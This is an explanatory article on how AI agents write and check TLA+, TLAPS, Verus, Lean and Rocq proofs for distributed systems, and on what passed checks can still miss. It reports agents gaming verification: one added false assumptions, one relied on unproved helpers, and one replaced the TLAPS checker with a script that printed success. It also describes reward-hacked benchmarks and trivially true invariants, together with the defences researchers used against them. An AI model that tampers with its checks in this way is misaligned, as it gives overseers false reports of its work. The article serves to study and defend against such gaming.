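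This is good evidence that repairing a procedure with TLC can help agents coordinate. But it compares checked procedures with unchecked ones, so it doesn't measure whether having a written procedure helps in the first place. It also covers only tasks where a version of the procedure failed the check, and TLC changed nothing in the 30 tasks that passed the first time.

A larger comparison covered all 48 tasks, with 432 runs for each way of coordinating the agents. The agents used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model:

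| How the agents coordinated | Met all objectives | Ended stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Checked procedure, with a monitor for locks and messages | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts based on the procedure, without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A central program handled all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The agents in the chat room had no tools for taking locks, so the missing procedure alone can't explain their poor results. The central program prevented the most deadlocks but couldn't adapt when an agent's tool failed, so many runs stopped just short of finishing.

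Even with the monitor, 8.8% of runs got stuck. The agents' procedure had passed TLC's checks, but they sometimes took its steps in a different order, and the monitor checked only which locks and messages they used.

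## Can AI prove a distributed system correct instead of testing a small model?

In 2026, an AI agent found an error that TLC had missed in a specification of MongoDB's distributed transactions. Researchers were turning the specification into a task for *TLAPS-Bench* at the time, a collection of properties that agents have to prove with the TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS). In MongoDB, transactions pass through routers, and a transaction sees the data as it was at its read timestamp. The specification let one transaction use two routers with different timestamps, so the transaction could combine data from two moments. TLC couldn't find this because the engineers had given it a model with only one router.

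A proof must hold for any number of routers, machines and steps, so it can't miss a case because the model was too small. AI agents can now write such proofs for the designs of some real distributed systems. Proving that the running program follows the design is much harder.

### Finding an inductive invariant

The proof for the election in the first section needed the inductive invariant `Backed`, which is true when every leader has the votes of a majority. The proof was short because the model has no network, so a candidate can read every machine's vote directly. In a real election, machines send their votes as messages, and a candidate can count only the votes that have arrived.

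Suppose the model has two more variables, `sent` and `received`. `sent` is the set of vote messages, where `<<m, c>>` means m votes for c. `received[c]` is the set of machines whose votes c has counted, including its own. `Win(c)` now requires `received[c]` to contain more than half of the machines.

The new version of `Backed` is that every leader has counted votes from a majority. This no longer rules out two leaders, because nothing connects the counted votes to the votes that machines actually cast. Both leaders could have counted b. The proof therefore needs another statement, in which `=>` means "implies":

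```
Counted == \A m, c \in Machine : m \in received[c] => vote[m] = c
```

The induction still fails. Picture a state in which b voted for itself, but the network contains a message that b votes for a. `Counted` is true until the message arrives, and then it becomes false. The election can never reach that state, but the proof has to include the reason:

```
Genuine == \A m, c \in Machine : <<m, c>> \in sent => vote[m] = c
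```

Now the induction works. A message enters the network in the same step as the vote it reports, and that vote never changes afterwards. If there were two leaders, some machine would appear in both majorities, and `Counted` would require it to have voted for both.

The requirement of at most one leader doesn't include `Counted` or `Genuine`, so someone has to discover them. A real protocol needs similar facts about its logs, restarts and snapshots, and each new fact must also remain true after every action.

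Agents use TLC to search for these facts. TLC starts from all states in which a proposed invariant is true, instead of from the initial state, and checks whether one step can make the invariant false. In the election, a counterexample would show the false message from b, and the agent could add `Genuine`. TLC can do this only for a small model, so TLAPS still has to check the final proof.

The choice of invariant can decide whether a proof succeeds. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, tried to prove two properties of leadership in a detailed specification of ZooKeeper. Terra developed a large set of invariants about the origins of transactions, queued messages and synchronisation. It wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs and used up its budget without proving either property. Astra treated both recorded votes and acknowledgments still in transit as claims that some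 machine supports a leader. In the election, this would combine `Counted` and `Genuine` into one statement. Astra could then use one argument for many actions, and it proved both properties.

### What proofs used to cost

People needed years to write proofs of this kind for working software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify, or 23 lines for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

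seL4 runs on a single machine, but two research projects did the same kind of work for distributed systems. IronFleet, the Microsoft project mentioned earlier, proved safety and liveness for two complete systems, down to the bytes of the network packets. Its engineers produced about 1,350 lines of proved code per person-year, compared with 435 for seL4. Verdi, a framework from the University of Washington, led to the first formally verified implementation of Raft. Its code and proofs together came to about 54,000 lines, and they covered safety only. Both projects still had bugs in parts that the proofs took for granted. They also required programmers to write the system inside the project's own framework, so they couldn't help with an existing program such as etcd.

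The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann sees proof writing as one of the best uses of language models. In *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), he argues that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. With Lean, only the kernel, a small part of the software, has to be correct for this to work. Leo de Moura, who created Lean and works at AWS, says in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that users can also export a proof and check it with other programs, two of which have been formally verified. TLAPS depends on more software because it passes its work to several automatic provers.

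An agent can also try to get around the checker. During the work on *TLAPS-Bench*, one agent added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Another relied on a helper statement it hadn't proved. A third replaced the TLAPS program with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved". The researchers now keep the specification and the property in files that the agent can't change, check that every helper statement has a proof, and repeat the final check on a clean system. Kleppmann's argument depends on keeping the theorem and the checker out of the agent's control in this way.

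### How many properties can agents prove?

TLAPS-Bench contains 265 properties from 95 specifications. The researchers tested OpenAI's models on the 70 hardest, from 12 specifications, and gave each model three attempts at every property. At the highest effort setting, the results were:

| AI model | Properties proved, out of 70 | Cost of all attempts | Cost per proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
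| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | $5,602 | $373 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 | $4 |

Sol's successful proofs averaged about 500 lines. The $11 price is tiny compared with the years of work behind seL4 or IronFleet, but those projects proved code correct, whereas these proofs are about designs that somebody had already specified. The price also leaves out the researchers' work preparing the tasks.

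The score of 31 out of 70 understates how well agents do on typical specifications, because the researchers remove tasks that have become too easy. Results also vary widely between systems. Fifteen of Sol's 31 proofs, including proofs of liveness properties, concern one protocol, FLASH, which keeps processors' memory caches consistent. For etcd's version of Raft, Sol proved that there is at most one leader per term, the numbered period that begins with an election. It failed to prove that committed log entries stay consistent and are never lost, which is what a database's customers care about most. Sol proved nothing about ZooKeeper.

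In most failed attempts, the agent didn't find a strong enough invariant or didn't connect its helper statements to the property. In another 537, it handed the whole property to an automatic prover instead of splitting it into steps. Astra did this with a scheme that keeps database transactions from interfering with each other. Its promising idea was to give every transaction a rank that increases along each dependency, so that no cycle of dependencies can form. It proved the supporting facts but then repeatedly submitted the hardest remaining part to the prover as a single step.

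The same tools have proved properties that nobody had proved by machine before. One proof is for Bosco, a protocol that lets machines agree even if some behave maliciously. Bosco previously had only a proof on paper. Other proofs cover the write-ahead logs of several databases, which engineers had model-checked heavily but never proved. The researchers also proved a property of the queue in which TLC stores unexplored states on disk.

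Murat Demirbas, a distributed-systems researcher at MongoDB who co-wrote the paper, had always avoided TLAPS because he didn't feel up to it. He writes on his blog, Metadata, that his "mind was blown" in the summer of 2026 when he saw Claude write TLAPS proofs.

### Thousands of proofs in Verus

Researchers at Reasonable, the company behind the election tutorial, collected 16,459 pairs of a TLA+ specification and a property, and translated them into Verus, the verifier for Rust. A conventional translation program produced 5,160 usable tasks, and Anthropic's Opus proved 3,094 of them. A second translator, an AI agent, produced 12,352 usable tasks. The researchers gave Opus 500 of these, all of which it had already proved in the first translation, and it proved 492. *TLA-Verus* reports a cost of roughly two dollars per proof.

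One AI model writes the proof, and a second reviews it without seeing the first one's conversation. The review matters most when the first model declares a property false. Sometimes the claim is correct and reveals a mistake in the specification, but the model may also be giving up on a hard proof. In one run, the reviewer rejected the claim and the first model went on to prove the property. The researchers say they still can't reliably tell a false property from a true one that is too hard to prove.

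They also tested eleven AI models on 40 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all of them. Liveness tasks were the hardest. In the first translation, the models together solved 58 of 110, compared with 73 to 76 in each of the other three categories. Liveness tasks were no longer than safety tasks, so length doesn't explain the difference.

A perfect score here is compatible with a score of 44% on TLAPS-Bench. A quarter of the 40 tasks here only require proving that variables keep values of the right type, and the researchers chose tasks they already knew an AI model could prove. TLAPS-Bench keeps the properties that are hard for agents to prove.

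The larger weakness of the Verus proofs is that they cover only the translated specifications. No proof shows that a translated specification means the same as the original. Verus can check Rust programs, but Reasonable's pipeline doesn't write any, and its researchers leave the link to real code for future work. Metadata makes both criticisms and adds that the paper should have compared its results with TLAPS, which can handle more liveness proofs than the researchers suggest.

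### The Raft libraries of etcd and HashiCorp

Antithesis has come closest to connecting AI-assisted proofs with production code. Raft has long had a proof, but the programs in which Lim reported bugs differ from the original protocol because programmers redesign parts of it for speed or add features the proof doesn't cover. In November 2026, Antithesis published proofs for the Raft designs used in two popular libraries, one from etcd and one from the software company HashiCorp.

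Claude Fable 5.2 read each library's code and wrote a TLA+ specification for it. Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne, who describe the project, say that people told the AI which features to include and which scenarios to model-check, reviewed the safety properties by hand, and made one refinement themselves.

The team then alternated between model checking, proof attempts and trace validation, which used recorded runs from Antithesis's testing platform. Each of the three exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the specification. A failed proof is useful because it can mean the design is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or the specification omits a rule the code follows. The team fixed the bugs, refined the specification and repeated the checks until the proofs succeeded and every recorded run matched the specification.

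The finished proofs establish Raft's core safety properties. Election Safety means each term has at most one leader. Leader Completeness means every later leader has all the entries that earlier leaders committed. State-Machine Safety means two machines never apply different commands at the same position in the log. The specifications of both libraries also include snapshots, transferring leadership to a chosen machine, and a preliminary vote that a machine holds before it starts a real election. The etcd specification covers writing to disk in the background and changing the set of machines, where etcd deliberately departs from the Raft paper.

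These results go further than Sol's proofs for etcd in TLAPS-Bench, which did not include the properties about committed entries. But an agent in the benchmark must accept the specification as it is, and the etcd specification there came from Specula, which writes specifications to match recorded runs. Antithesis could choose the features and shape the specification to make the proof easier. A team that wants a proof of its own system could do the same, so the benchmark may understate what people and AI can achieve together.

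The proofs cover only the specified features of the libraries' designs, with the team's fixes and workarounds included. They establish safety, but they don't guarantee that a cluster ever elects a leader. The link between specification and code is still tested rather than proved, so mismatches that don't appear in the recorded runs can go undetected. Antithesis sells this kind of testing, but it has published the specifications and proofs for both libraries, so outsiders can check them.

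### Proofs about the code itself

Two other projects from the autumn of 2026 proved properties of compiled programs, which are the instructions a processor executes. This leaves no gap between the design specification and the code.

Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. They describe the project in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains how the method turns such a test into a proof:

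1. A compiler combines the library and its test into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a published instruction set.
2. The pipeline turns the test into a theorem. Instead of trying some random inputs, the theorem covers all inputs up to a size limit.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

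A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total. Roughly 600,000 of those are for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but no one needs to read them if the theorem states the right property and the kernel that checks the proofs works correctly.

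The work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. This is a stronger kind of result, since a program can avoid crashing and still give wrong answers.

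Each of the 239 theorems covers only how one test uses the library. A test might open a file, read it and close it, while a real application might read from two files in turn. *Pre-QED* shows that such a proof can be correct while the library still has bugs. It also offers, for 29 libraries, new test programs that cover every permitted use. Proving these programs correct is an open challenge.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code went beyond crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the system's agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, in more than three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million lines for the whole study. The proofs cover a small program that uses Signal's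 library for two-person conversations, and leave out other parts of the library.

### Why distributed systems are harder

Padhye and Wayne point out that both projects model only single-threaded programs. In such a program, the current state and the input determine the next state, so a proof can follow the instructions one after another. A second thread can change memory between any two of those instructions. If each thread executes 18,000 instructions, the number of ways they can interleave has more than 10,000 digits. A proof doesn't have to list them all, but it has to show for each instruction that the other thread can't invalidate the facts the proof relies on at that point.

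The properties also differ, because a proof that a program never crashes is about one copy of the program, while `OneLeader` is about all the machines and the messages between them. In the faulty election where a machine can vote twice, the cluster could have two leaders even if every machine ran code proven never to crash.

IronFleet handled this by dividing the proof. One part showed that the code on a single machine follows the protocol, and another showed that any number of machines following the protocol meet the requirement. Each machine ran single-threaded code in a loop and, in each round, received its messages before it sent any, so the proof could treat a whole round as one action of the protocol.

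AI has now produced large proofs of both types, but for different systems. Claude and AlphaProof Code have proved single-threaded code correct, and Antithesis has proved protocol designs correct for any number of machines. Combining both types of proof for one system looks like a reasonable next step, but it would be easiest for a new program with IronFleet's simple structure. A production library with many threads would need either a redesign or much harder proofs. Padhye and Wayne write that the field is "not yet at the point" of proving distributed safety properties of production systems directly from their code.

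Smaller examples exist. Two sets of proof tasks for AI, VeruSAGE and Vero, include IronKV, the distributed key-value store from IronFleet, but people designed that system with verification in mind. The two-phase commit trial in the previous section also produced verified code, but that protocol has only a handful of rules, whereas the etcd specification in TLAPS-Bench has 601 lines.

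## What can still be wrong when every check passes?

A passed check means that a program or design meets its stated requirements as long as certain assumptions about the machines, disks and network are true. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two remaining gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what somebody wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. A proof closes neither, and a more detailed description of the world helps only partly, because it may still leave something out.

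Engineers can close both gaps for very small problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and the requirement is simply that it output the right sum. Even then, a proof that the sums are correct doesn't cover the circuit's speed or power use.

### False assumptions about disks, networks and tools

The best evidence about what proofs leave open comes from three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi's version of Raft, and Chapar, a key-value store. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched them for more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

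| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, but one in Verdi destroyed data. Every 1,000 events, the server saved a snapshot of its state, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost both. In Chapar, the algorithm depended on a reliable network, but the program used UDP, which may lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an older one.

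One crash happened in code that had been proved correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. When a machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed its missing entries ran out of memory.

If the automatic prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The IronFleet download also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

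The proofs were still effective against protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for such bugs and found none, whereas a year of bug reports from four unproved systems, including etcd and ZooKeeper, contained 12. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are much larger and have far more features. Three research prototypes are also a small sample.

A disk could undermine the election among three machines in the same way. If the disk reports a vote as saved before storing it, a power cut can lead to the double vote that the design rules out, even though TLC's result for the design is still correct.

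### Properties that are true for the wrong reason

One of the two specification bugs was in a test program for Chapar. In the program, a user uploads a photo and then writes a post about it, and anyone who can see the post should also see the photo. The program was meant to check that the photo wasn't empty, but it checked the post instead. It had just established that the post contained text, so the check could never fail.

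Hillel Wayne finds that almost every specification written by AI checks properties that only repeat its own definitions. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, from March 2026, he examines a project with AI-written specifications in Alloy and TLA+. Under the Alloy specification, a machine may import a snapshot of data if the policy allows unsigned snapshots or the snapshot is signed. The specification then checks that a machine may import any signed snapshot and may not import an unsigned one if the policy forbids it, which only restates the rule. The file also doesn't compile, so nobody can have run the check.

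In the TLA+ specification, one action records that a dangerous input was detected and, in the same step, sets the decision to "block". The invariant requires the decision to be "block" whenever a dangerous input has been detected.

Wayne calls such properties "obvious". They fail only if somebody forgets a condition or a variable. An obvious property of the election would be that a machine is in the set of leaders right after it wins. `OneLeader` is what he calls a subtle property, because only a combination of steps by several machines can break it. Claude also failed to write a good liveness property for Wayne and a client, even with explicit instructions.

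He mentions one exception, an AI-assisted specification by Cheng Huang of Microsoft. It requires every read to return a version at least as new as any version committed earlier. But Huang is an expert, and his system already had a specification in P.

These are the observations of one consultant, Wayne, who thought they might be obsolete by June. TLC has since found 200 bugs in real systems using specifications written by Specula, so AI can write properties that matter. But Specula has to cite evidence for each invariant and compare its specification with the running code, and a beginner who asks only for a specification that passes has neither safeguard.

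A property can also be empty because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a set of tests for AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. The original statement, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", was deliberately wrong, since the right answer is 45. The AI model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is never true, and Lean accepts a proof of the false conclusion.

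### Requirements that TLA+ can't express

Some requirements go unchecked because TLA+ has no direct way to state them. As Computer Things explains, a TLA+ property must be true of each behaviour separately, so it can't express that something is possible, such as "b can become leader" or "this game can be won".

The engineer can get around this by having TLC check the opposite claim, that b never becomes leader. TLC rejects the claim and prints a run in which b wins. This shows that b can win from the initial state, but not that some machine can still win from every later state. That stronger claim is false in this election, because once all three machines have voted for themselves, none can win.

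TLA+ also can't directly compare two runs of a system. Suppose a phone should never use more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode. Showing a violation takes two runs with the same actions, one in each mode. Many security requirements have this form, such as the rule that an outsider must see the same thing whatever the secret data is. Engineers can sometimes compare two copies of the system within one specification, but the number of states grows quickly. Two independent copies of the election have 1,444 states instead of 38.

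A requirement that 95% of requests finish within five milliseconds is harder still, because it concerns the proportion of slow requests across many runs. TLA+ also deals with the order of events rather than real time. An engineer can add a counter to represent a clock, as Trencséni did for PaxosLease, but someone still has to make sure the real clocks behave like the counter.

Even "delete followed by undo restores the original" needs a workaround. It spans two steps, but a TLA+ safety property can compare only neighbouring states, so the engineer has to add a variable that records earlier states.

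### Requirements nobody wrote down

IronFleet's specification left out a property that its tools could easily have checked. Clients resend a request when they get no answer, so a server has to recognise duplicates. Otherwise a request to add one to a counter might add two. IronFleet's program recognised duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification.

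The developers replied that they already knew about this and that their definition of correctness didn't cover it. They added a comment to the code. Anyone who used IronFleet without knowing this could have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

AI agents find such gaps much faster than people do. In a widely repeated story, an agent made a database six times faster by making it stop storing data. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) repeats the story from a talk by Ion Stoica of UC Berkeley. The original account is in a paper from Stoica's group, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which describes Jitskit, a set of AI agents that design, write and test key-value stores for a particular workload.

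After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a sixfold jump in throughput. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the function that reads values. The benchmark computed its test values from the key and a small seed, so the agent stored a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. All the returned values were correct, and the whole workload now fit in memory. In one of the project's sample configurations, 250 million values of 100 bytes would take 25 GB, and their seeds only 4 GB.

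Krentsel and colleagues, some of whom also built Jitskit, see both gaps here. The benchmark's values were predictable, and nobody had written that the store must keep whatever its clients supply. The second point is debatable, because the sample requirements in the original paper do state that a read returns the last value written. The agent's program would break this rule as soon as a client stored an unpredictable value, so an attempt to prove the rule for all possible values would have failed. The case is therefore better evidence against relying on a fixed benchmark than against formal specification.

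Another of Jitskit's failures is a clearer case of a missing requirement. The researchers gave it a memory budget of 8 GB, and its program used all of it before receiving any requests, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds. No one had thought to require that a program leave some memory free. Once the researchers added that requirement, the same agent left about 15% free.

### When one AI writes the specification, the code and the tests

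Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A faulty program passes verification only if the specification or the verifier has a matching fault. As an invented example, suppose a programmer misunderstands a rule 5% of the time, and the specification's author independently makes the matching mistake 5% of the time. Both mistakes would occur together in 0.25% of cases. If one AI model writes both the program and the specification from the same misunderstanding, the figure could be close to 5%.

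For example, an agent might invent a rule that a shop should ignore duplicate refund requests. Its specification allows one refund per customer and amount, its code drops the second request, and its tests confirm this. Every check passes, but a customer who returns two items at the same price gets a refund for only one.

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because reviewers who work from the same requirements and assumptions may share the same blind spots, as Krentsel and colleagues point out. A study that Tolmach and Klaus cite found that AI-written specifications for Verus left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI models judging the specifications missed a quarter of these failures. In another study they cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% were faithful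 to the original. These studies tested mathematics and individual programs, so the rates for distributed protocols may differ.

Rewarding an agent for passing checks also gives it an incentive to weaken the specification. Spencer and colleagues saw a small instance of this in a version of TLA-Prover trained with a different method. TLC accepted seven of its 30 specifications, but one of the seven had an invariant that amounted to "true".

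Outright cheating seems to be less common than ordinary incompleteness. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how coding agents do on visible and hidden tests. In its most extreme example, a program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate tricks were rare, and agents far more often wrote features that worked separately but not together. In a database task, agents wrote separate code for filtering, joining and grouping records. Each part passed its own tests, but queries that combined them failed.

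### Testing the specification itself

Engineers can test a property by planting a fault that it should catch. In the election, deleting the condition `vote[m] = None` from `Vote` makes `OneLeader` fail, as it should. If TLC had still reported success, the property would have been too weak.

TLA-Prover's check alters the invariant instead of the system, for instance by turning `<=` into `>=`. This exposes an invariant that is simply "true", but not every useless one. Consider this invariant for three machines:

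```
Cardinality(leaders) <= 3
```

The property can never fail, since there are only three machines. Changing its comparison to `>=` makes it fail in the initial state, where there are no leaders, so the original property would pass TLA-Prover's check. Deleting the condition from `Vote` exposes the weakness, because TLC still reports success with two leaders.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that plants faults in IronFleet's code by disabling random statements. It found ways to disable the handling of duplicates without failing verification, so the method can expose a real gap in a specification. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, and the researchers already knew which functions to try. When a planted fault passes verification, someone also has to decide whether it matters.

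They confirmed the same gap with a proof. They combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value. A counter should not behave this way, so the proof showed that a requirement was missing.

The verifier needs testing too. Giving it a claim known to be false would have exposed the fault in IronFleet's build tool. The researchers' full set of tests, which also injects disk and network errors, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding those bugs, so this figure doesn't predict how many new bugs the tests would catch.

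A team should also check that the system can reach the states it is supposed to reach. In the election example, the engineer can give TLC the invariant `leaders = {}`, which says that no machine ever becomes leader, and expect it to fail. The typing error from the first section prevented every machine from standing, so TLC would find no violation, and that would reveal the mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how many faulty specifications such checks catch, but they take seconds on a small model.

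### Keeping the agent away from its checks

The simplest way to stop an agent from weakening a specification is to store it where the agent can't change it. TLAPS-Bench did this after agents added false assumptions and replaced the checker. A locked specification can still be wrong, and Specula had to repair its own specifications for all 48 systems it examined. Teams therefore also need a way for a person to approve corrections.

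*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes hiding the checks from the agent that writes the code. SpecBench's results support this, because its hidden tests exposed faults that the visible ones missed. Liu and colleagues made Jitskit's benchmark unpredictable by adding random data that changes with every run. They also added an auditor, another AI agent that regularly inspects the code for tricks and writes new tests against them.

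With these changes, Jitskit produced programs that passed all the tests for 18 workloads and were faster than the best existing databases on each. Claude Code without the special tools either cheated or produced slower programs. But the two differ in several ways besides the auditor, so the comparison doesn't show how much the auditor contributed. It was also a person who discovered the trick with the seeds.

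Fonseca and colleagues recommend that someone other than a specification's author write its tests. At AWS, two engineers who independently specified the same algorithm found the same bug. Two copies of one AI model with the same instructions are much less independent than those engineers were. A second author is most useful when they have information the first one lacked, such as old incident reports or conversations with customers.

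### Human review and production monitoring

Someone who knows what the system is for has to decide whether the properties are the right ones. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves this decision to people, and Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving them concrete examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state the general rule against it. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid one.

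A short list of properties is practical to review, but missing properties are harder to notice than wrong ones. Even Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for faults, didn't see at first that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicates. There is little evidence on how often reviewers of AI-written properties catch such omissions.

Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests keeping a record of judgements that no program can check, such as whether a set of tests is sufficient. The agent making a judgement writes down its reasons and the files it relied on. If one of those files changes, the project's automatic checks fail until an agent reviews the judgement. Other agents can also re-examine old judgements and may spot something the first agent overlooked. Matsakis finds the technique helpful but gives no measurements.

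Production monitoring is the only one of these remedies that observes the real environment. Krentsel and colleagues want a monitor for each important requirement and assumption. For the key-value store, one monitor could check that clients get back the values they wrote. Monitors based on a faulty specification may have the same gaps, so they also recommend independent measurements. They advise testing new code on copies of real requests, then releasing it to a few users, and being ready to return to the old version.

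Their paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how well this works. Datadog's experience with redis-rust offers some support, since only copied requests in a staging environment revealed that the program used eight times as much memory as Redis. Monitoring is less useful against permanent data loss, because the data may already be gone by the time an alarm goes off.

### Is a detailed specification just another program?

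People can review a specification only if it is easier to understand than the code. Gabriella Gonzalez doubts that any specification precise enough to generate a program is easier to understand. Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) examines Symphony, an OpenAI project that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification in English and invited people to have an agent build the program from it.

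OpenAI's specification for Symphony lists database fields, gives a formula for the delay before each retry and includes passages of near-complete code. It is one sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, and the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on the simple task of creating an empty repository. Gonzalez concludes that anyone who mainly wants to save time should write the code directly.

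This was one attempt in March 2026, and a newer agent might succeed. The broader argument doesn't depend on the agent's skill, because someone still has to make every decision that matters. Formal specifications can also be long. The one for Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework is half as long as the replication code it describes.

A list of required properties, by contrast, leaves most decisions open. `OneLeader` takes one line, whatever the size of the program. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data-compression program with a similarly short requirement. Compressing data and then decompressing it must return the original. AI agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a program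 in Rust, although other libraries were faster still.

This is good evidence that one property can protect a program through many rewrites. But a program that leaves its input unchanged also returns the original data, so the proof can't replace tests of how much smaller the files become. Similarly, `OneLeader` can't guarantee that the election ever produces a leader. Lim notes that formal specifications are rarely complete in practice. A few properties can rule out the errors a team fears most, but tests and monitoring have to cover whatever the team leaves unspecified.

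## Does AI remove the reasons for slow adoption?

In December 2025, Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. His reasons were that proofs are about to become much cheaper, that AI-written code needs them, and that a proof checker's precision makes up for a language model's unreliability. Most of his argument about proofs of code also applies to checking designs.

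### Kleppmann's three premises

The first premise, that proofs will become cheap, has held up best. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write large proofs about software, and proving seL4 correct took half a person-day per line of code. For most systems, that is more than the bugs would cost, partly because the cost of bugs often falls on users rather than developers. When he made the prediction, an expert still had to guide the AI. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager" for the proof as a whole. Less than a year after the prediction, Anthropic had published Claude's proofs about 123 libraries, and an AI model could prove hard properties of distributed designs for about $11 each.

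The second premise is that people can't review all the code AI writes, so the AI should prove it correct. Kleppmann expects engineers will eventually ignore the code, just as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces. Anthropic also argues that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so testing and patching no longer protect software well enough.

Keles and colleagues at Datadog point out a weakness in the comparison with compilers. Programmers came to trust compilers because a programming language has an exact meaning, whereas a coding agent starts from ordinary English. Checking code also doesn't always require a proof. Datadog, for instance, checked Helix mainly by simulation.

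The third premise, that a checker rejects an AI's mistakes, applies to mistakes in the proof but not in the specification, and it assumes that the checker works. Konnov tested the TLA+ checkers with a program that generated about 20 million specifications and compared the checkers' verdicts. The program exposed 110 problems, including 22 wrong verdicts, of which 17 came from Apalache and four from TLC. In one case, Apalache rounded division towards zero while TLC rounded down, so −7 divided by 2 would be −3 in Apalache and −4 in TLC. Konnov notes that nobody would write some of the failing formulas by hand, but an automatic translator might.

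Lean has a smaller core to trust, but that core can also have bugs. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (Helwer, 2026) links to an August 2026 postmortem of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which is the kind of bug that can let a checker accept a false proof. Lean users can recheck a proof with a second program. When TLC reports no error, it leaves no proof to recheck, so the user would have to run the search again with another tool. Kleppmann's third premise is therefore weaker for model checking than for proofs.

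### Verification as a way to save time

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, goes further than Kleppmann. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he argues that verification will speed up projects instead of slowing them down. He says a company that now spends months testing a component for new hardware could have an AI write and prove it in hours, but he gives no measured case of this.

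De Moura also proposes an easier way to write specifications. A person and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast one and proves that both always give the same answer. This suits a calculation better than a protocol, where the difficulty is the order of events on several machines. For protocols, de Moura points to Veil, a tool built on Lean that combines model checking with proof. Its developers proved that the consensus protocol Rabia is safe for any number of machines, and found an inconsistency in an earlier verification that two other tools had missed. For simpler protocols, Claude Code can find most of the necessary invariants within minutes.

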